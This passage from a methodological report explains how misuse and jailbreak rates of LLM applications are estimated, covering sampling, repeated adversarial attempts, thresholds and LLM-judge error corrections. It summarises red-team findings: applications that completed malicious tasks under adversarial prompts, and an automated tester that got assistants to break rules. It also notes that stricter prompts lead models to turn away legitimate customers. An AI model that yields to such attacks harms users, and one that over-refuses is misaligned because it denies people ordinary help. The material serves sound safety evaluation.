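Other assistants broke rules too. The same tester, with no further training, got an assistant built on a Gemma model to break eight of the 20 rules. Mishra and colleagues also trained a larger tester for τ-bench, a customer-service test designed by other researchers, and wrote ten rules for that test. The larger tester found 29 violations of three rules in 50 conversations, compared with 13 violations of two rules before training.

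### How much of the variation instructions explain

Nobody has measured both the prompts and the behavior of a large sample of live applications, so there is no reliable estimate of how much of the variation comes from instructions. A rough comparison from experiments suggests that, for direct requests, the prompt can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. With one-paragraph prompts, the five models in Lei and colleagues' test refused between 18% and 89% of direct out-of-scope questions, a spread of 71 points. Adding the other seven paragraphs raised individual models' refusal rates by 10 to 53 points and narrowed the spread to 29 points.

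Prompts may matter even more on AgentBuilder, because every application there runs on Wenxin. Either 27 or 33 of the 49 popular applications handled at least 15 categories of task (Zhang and colleagues give conflicting figures). Differences between model companies can't explain why the rest handled fewer. Fixed workflows and tools explain some of the difference, but the prompt-swap experiment shows that changing the prompt's wording alone can move an application well below 15 categories.

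The developer's instructions explain much less of how applications respond to adversarial prompts. On AgentBuilder, 47 of the same 49 applications completed a malicious task when given such prompts. If 57% of those applications had capability constraints, as the public prompts did, then about 28 had them, and at least 26 of those still completed a malicious task. In *OffTopicEval*, four of the five models refused fewer than 30% of disguised questions even with the full eight-paragraph prompts, although the questions were harmless.

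A developer can add further reminders and stricter wording, but these cause some models to turn away many legitimate customers. Ordinary code enforces rules about actions more reliably. For example, a booking tool can reject a request that exceeds the passenger limit or lacks a recorded confirmation, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

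## How sampling and scoring change the estimate

Two research teams can study the same applications and report misuse rates of 0.3% and 90% without either making a mistake. Suppose a store lists 100,000 applications. Three hundred openly offer forbidden help, 2,000 would carry out a malicious request if a user simply asked, and each one has a 14% chance of giving in to any single adversarial prompt. The result depends on what a team counts:

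| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Listings that openly offer forbidden help | 0.3% |
| Applications that carry out a plain malicious request | 2% |
| Applications that give in to one adversarial prompt | 14% |
| Applications that give in at least once in 15 adversarial attempts | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but the first and last are close to the 0.27% that Shen and colleagues found in GPT Store listings and the 89.45% that Zhang and colleagues found among popular applications. In real studies, the choice of sample and the judge's mistakes change the figures further.

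### Counting applications or counting users

The 50 custom GPTs that Zhang and colleagues tested were less than 0.01% of those they collected, yet the top 50 on each platform had between 46.59% and 72.76% of its users. Let *y* be 1 if an application fails a test and 0 if it passes, let *u* be its number of users, and let *N* be the number of applications. There are then two reasonable rates:

$$\text{per application}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i,\qquad \text{per user}=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,y_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

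Suppose the 50 most popular applications in a store of 100,000 have 60% of the users. If 90% of those 50 fail, compared with 20% of the rest, the rate per application is about 20%, because the 50 are only 0.05% of the store. The rate per user is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, if the failing applications in each group are about as popular as the others. A platform planning its reviews needs the rate per application, while the rate per user is a better guide to how many people use an application that could fail.

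Testing only the top 50 applications leaves both the per-user and per-application failure rates uncertain. If the top 50 have a share *s* of users and a per-user failure rate *r*, the per-user rate for the whole platform lies between *sr* (if no other application fails) and *sr* + 1 − *s* (if all of them do). With *r* at 90%, the range is 42% to 95% for the lowest user share in the study and 65% to 93% for the highest. The per-application range is much wider. Under adversarial prompts, 46 of the 50 custom GPTs failed, which on its own is compatible with a store-wide rate anywhere from 0.008% to 99.999%.

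A study that combines platforms also needs to weight them. Weighting Zhang and colleagues' four platforms by number of listings, instead of almost equally, would raise the share of applications that handle 15 or more categories from 72% to about 90%, because custom GPTs did so most often. It would lower the rate for plain malicious requests from 8.5% to 6.2%. Both weighted figures would still describe only popular applications.

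A few applications can largely determine a rate per user. The misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues found had an average of 361 interactions each, or about 740,000 in total. One GPT that rewrites text to evade AI detectors had 300,000 of them. If a researcher decided that this GPT didn't break the rules, the total use of misused GPTs would fall by about 40%, even though their count would fall by only one.

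### Mass publishers, dead listings and search terms

One developer had listed 8,530 custom GPTs, about 1.5% of those Zhang and colleagues collected. If all of these GPTs shared a fault, that developer alone would add 1.5 percentage points to a store-wide rate, more than five times the 0.27% rate for misused listings. Nineteen developers had each made over 1,000 GPTs, so together they must have supplied at least 4.6% of the collection.

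Counting developers instead of GPTs also changes the estimate. Shen and colleagues identified 1,634 developers of misused GPTs and 284,614 developers of other GPTs, so about 0.57% of developers had published a misused GPT, which is twice the rate per GPT. Most of those 1,634 developers had made only one misused GPT, while the average developer in the store had published between two and three GPTs.

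A sample that contains copies is less informative than its size suggests, since 100 applications made from one template are closer to one observation than to 100. A researcher can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples developers and keeps each developer's applications together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method in a comparison of peer reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the comparisons for each, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

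Keeping dead listings in the denominator lowers the rate. In the website study by Kaya and colleagues, 62.5% of the sampled sites had a chatbot that answered. If 40% of those chatbots failed a test, the rate among all sampled sites would be 25%. Counting only apps that are still online can also lower the rate. The 2,051 misused GPTs are the total that Shen and colleagues found over seven months, and OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them by late September 2024. A later count of those still online would have been at most 735, or about 0.1% of the collection.

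Search terms have a similar effect if they find bad applications more easily than good ones. If the true share is θ and a bad application is *a* times as likely to turn up, the share in the search results is

$$\frac{a\theta}{a\theta+1-\theta}$$

With a true share of 1% and *a* = 10, this gives 9.2%. Rodriguez and colleagues raised their rate in this way by searching for words such as "girlfriend" and "hacking". GPTracker's search terms were neutral in subject but all in English. Korean GPTs made up 6.34% of the misused GPTs and 2.08% of the rest, so misuse was around three times as common among them as in the whole collection. But even if Korean listings made up 10% of the store, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.32%.

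### How much a small sample can rule out

None of the 50 popular custom GPTs completed a malicious task on a plain request. If a share θ of similar GPTs would do so, the chance that 50 random ones all refuse is (1 − θ)⁵⁰. A 95% interval conventionally leaves a 2.5% chance at each end, so its upper limit is

$$1-0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.071$$

A true rate of about 7% is therefore still compatible with no failures in 50.

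For the 17 applications out of 199 that did comply, a standard method is the Wilson interval. With an observed rate *p̂*, a sample of *n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The formula gives a range of 5.4% to 13.3%. For Coze alone, where 13 of 50 applications complied, it gives 16% to 40%. For the share of applications that failed under adversarial prompts, 178 in all, it gives 84% to 93%.

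These intervals account only for random sampling error, but nobody chose these applications at random. The researchers tested all of the 50 most used custom GPTs, so the results for that group have no sampling error. The 7% limit applies to a hypothetical wider group of similar, heavily used GPTs. It doesn't apply to the whole store, where most GPTs have few users and may differ in how carefully their prompts were written. Testing the next 500 most popular GPTs would narrow the interval but do little to make the sample represent the whole store.

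### Repeated attempts

Suppose an application completes a forbidden task on any one attempt with probability *p*. It refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, it refuses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The any-success rate is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 5% per attempt, this comes to 14% after three attempts and 87% after 40.

In practice, attempts are correlated. Some applications are weaker than others, and one that has refused a prompt twice will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case, 5% of applications always fail and the others never do, so further attempts change nothing. Researchers often model the cases in between with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that differ from one application to the next. With its two parameters α and β, the any-success rate becomes

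$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

All three rows in this table have the same average failure rate on a single attempt. The middle row uses α = 0.5 and β = 9.5.

| Applications | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 15 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally weak, attempts independent | 5% | 14% | 54% | 87% |
| Unequally weak | 5% | 13% | 38% | 57% |
| 5% always fail, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

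The success rate for a single attempt is not enough to predict how often at least one of several attempts will succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that fits a Beta distribution to a small number of attempts. SABER can, for example, use 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily unequal numbers of attempts produce a misleading comparison. Earlier researchers had reported that one attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival attack on 31%, but they gave the first attack 392 tries at each request and judged the second on a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even an attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

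Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under 49 settings of two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they sent 160 requests without adversarial wording 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier study, which reported 31% for one reply from the same model, though with different settings and a different judge.

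If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a 14% chance of success for at least one of 15 to work on 89.45% of the 199 applications. Probably none of the actual prompts had that success rate, because one of the five adversarial prompts worked on many custom GPTs that resisted the other four. A separate success rate for each prompt would be much more informative.

### Thresholds and mild questions

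Lowering Zhang and colleagues' threshold for a capability upgrade from 15 of the 20 categories to 10 would raise the GPT Store count only from 49 to 50. The count could change much more on the other platforms, but the researchers show the distribution only in a chart. In total, at least 144 applications would meet the lower threshold, because that many reached 15, and the number is probably not far above the 172 that answered general-knowledge questions. That would put the rate between 72% and about 86%.

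The choice of threshold matters most when many applications score close to it. Suppose an application has a 65% chance of handling each of the 20 categories, so it handles 13 on average. If the categories are independent, it reaches 15 only 25% of the time but reaches 10 about 95% of the time. A group of such applications would therefore look quite well controlled with a threshold of 15 and almost uncontrolled with a threshold of 10.

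The results of listing scans also depend on the threshold. In the hand-labelled test for GPTracker, a cut-off of 0.70 caught 83% of the misused GPTs, while one of 0.90 caught only 21%. If the same held across the store, the stricter cut-off would have reduced the published rate from 0.27% to about 0.07%. This is a rough estimate because the test set, unlike the store, contained similar numbers of GPTs from most score ranges. The human review had a smaller effect. The two reviewers agreed on 85.66% of cases, and counting every GPT that either considered misused would have raised the rate to about 0.33%.

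One harmless question in a test set can push an any-success rate towards 100%, because an application needs to answer only one question to count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not in two, and was borderline in seven. Zhang and colleagues describe their malicious questions too briefly to rule out that some were harmless.

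### How often LLM judges are wrong

The judge in the 199-application study was right in 283 of 300 sampled cases. Allowing for sampling error, its error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. That may seem small, but errors accumulate when one positive verdict is enough to count an application. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 independent judgements is

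$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 0.55$$

More than half of the applications that did nothing out of scope or malicious would therefore count as failures. Requiring two flagged replies would reduce this to 19%, and requiring three would bring it below 5%, but a stricter rule would also miss applications that really failed once.

The 300 checks probably provide little evidence about malicious requests. Each application received about 200 harmless requests and six malicious ones, each tried up to three times. If the sample had the same mix, only about 9 to 25 of the 300 checks involved a malicious request.

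LLM judges can disagree widely about the same replies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave 596 replies to four automated judges. Three people had already labelled each reply, and the majority label was "harmful" for 270 of them (45%). The table shows the attack's success rate according to each judge, calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Replies it calls harmful | Harmful replies it catches | Harmless replies it wrongly flags |
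|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 53% | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3% | 6% | 1% |

So a study could report 3% or 53% depending only on its judge. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't refine their instructions. GPT-4o, which judged the 199 applications, might therefore do much better, but the experiment didn't include it.

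Adversarial prompts make judging harder because they often produce strange or evasive replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were labeled harmful. The paper's text gives this share as 78%, apparently by mistake, since the counts fit the rest of the paper better. The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

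This was a severe test, because the selection had removed the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. But it shows that a study that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever its judge flags collects the judge's mistakes along with the real successes. The labels were also fairly generous to the attacks, because a reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

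LLM judges have other weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the answers they compare. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of LLM judges.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Medical screening has the same difficulty, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity *Se* (the share of real failures it catches) and its specificity *Sp* (the share of acceptable cases it correctly clears). If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

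$$m = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is real failures and the second is false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, which only requires solving for θ:

$$\theta=\frac{m+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications fail, and a judge gives one verdict on each, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 495 of the 9,900 others. The reported rate is 5.85%, almost six times the truth, and only 15% of the flagged applications have really failed. The correction recovers the right answer:

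$$\frac{0.0585+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=0.01$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates the rate when the true rate θ is below (1 − *Sp*)/(2 − *Se* − *Sp*) and understates it when θ is above that value. For the judge in this example, that value is one third.

The correction can only be as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the estimate:

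$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{n_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

*n* is the number of cases the judge scored, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failing cases that people labelled. With *n* = 1,000 and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 1% has a margin of about 5.3 percentage points, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero. Scoring a million more cases would reduce the margin only to 5.0 points. With *n* still at 1,000, labelling 2,000 acceptable cases would reduce it to 2.0 points. Estimating a low rate therefore requires checking the judge carefully on acceptable cases.

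The correction also assumes that the judge does better than chance, meaning that it flags real failures more often than acceptable cases, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is small. That sum is about 0.05 for the weakest judge in Gao's table, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

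Gao and Schwinn's team recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful). For Gao's trained classifier, this lowers the reported rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the rate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate, because precision doesn't account for the failures a judge misses. Precision also depends on how common failures are. The classifier's precision was 84% on these replies but would be about 6% if only 1% of replies were harmful.

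The Rogan–Gladen correction can be reused on another sample only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first, the judge flags 90% of failures and 30% of acceptable replies, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of failures and 16% of acceptable replies, so the measured rate is 46%. A text-only judge might well make different mistakes on Poe's image generators than on Coze's chatbots, so researchers should check it separately on each platform.

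An any-success rate counts an application as compromised if at least one attempt succeeds, so each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. The judge's specificity for a whole application is therefore its specificity for one reply raised to the power *k*, the number of attempts. The table applies this to the 199 applications, assuming that the judge misses no real failures and makes 15 independent judgements per application under adversarial prompts and three for plain requests.

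| False alarms per reply | Corrected rate, adversarial prompts | Corrected rate, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 88% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 86% | 2.8% |
| 5.7% (every known error a false alarm) | 75% | Below zero |

Correcting for the judge's errors changes the high figure fairly little but could reduce the low one almost to zero. If the corrected estimate falls below zero, the assumed error rate doesn't fit the data. The judge also seems to have seldom misread plain refusals, since it flagged none of the 99 applications on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder in at least 297 verdicts. With a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, that would happen in only about one in 400 studies. Most of the 17 applications therefore probably did comply. This evidence doesn't apply to the 178, because replies to adversarial prompts may be harder to judge.

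### What a comparable report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues note that readers often can't correct these problems afterwards unless researchers recorded their results in great detail. Publishing the verdict on every attempt would let others recalculate a rate with different weights, thresholds and numbers of tries. The table lists the minimum a report needs, with the 199-application study as an example.

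| Item | What to state | In the 199-application study |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Which applications could enter the sample, how the researchers found them, and how many were dead or copies | The 50 most used on each of four platforms, one of them unavailable |
| Weights | Whether each application, developer, platform or user counts equally | Applications count equally; share of users given only as a range |
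| Attempts | Number of prompts and retries, with the success rate for each prompt | Five adversarial prompts, three tries after a refusal; few rates for individual prompts |
| Threshold | The rule for counting a failure, and results under other rules | 15 of 20 categories, or one malicious task |
| Judge error | False alarms and misses separately, for each kind of request and platform | 283 of 300 correct, not separated |
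| Model version | The exact base model behind each application | Names of model series only |
| Date | When the tests ran | Dates for collecting listings, not for tests |
| Base-model control | The same prompts, retries and judge applied to the base model without the application | None for the malicious requests |
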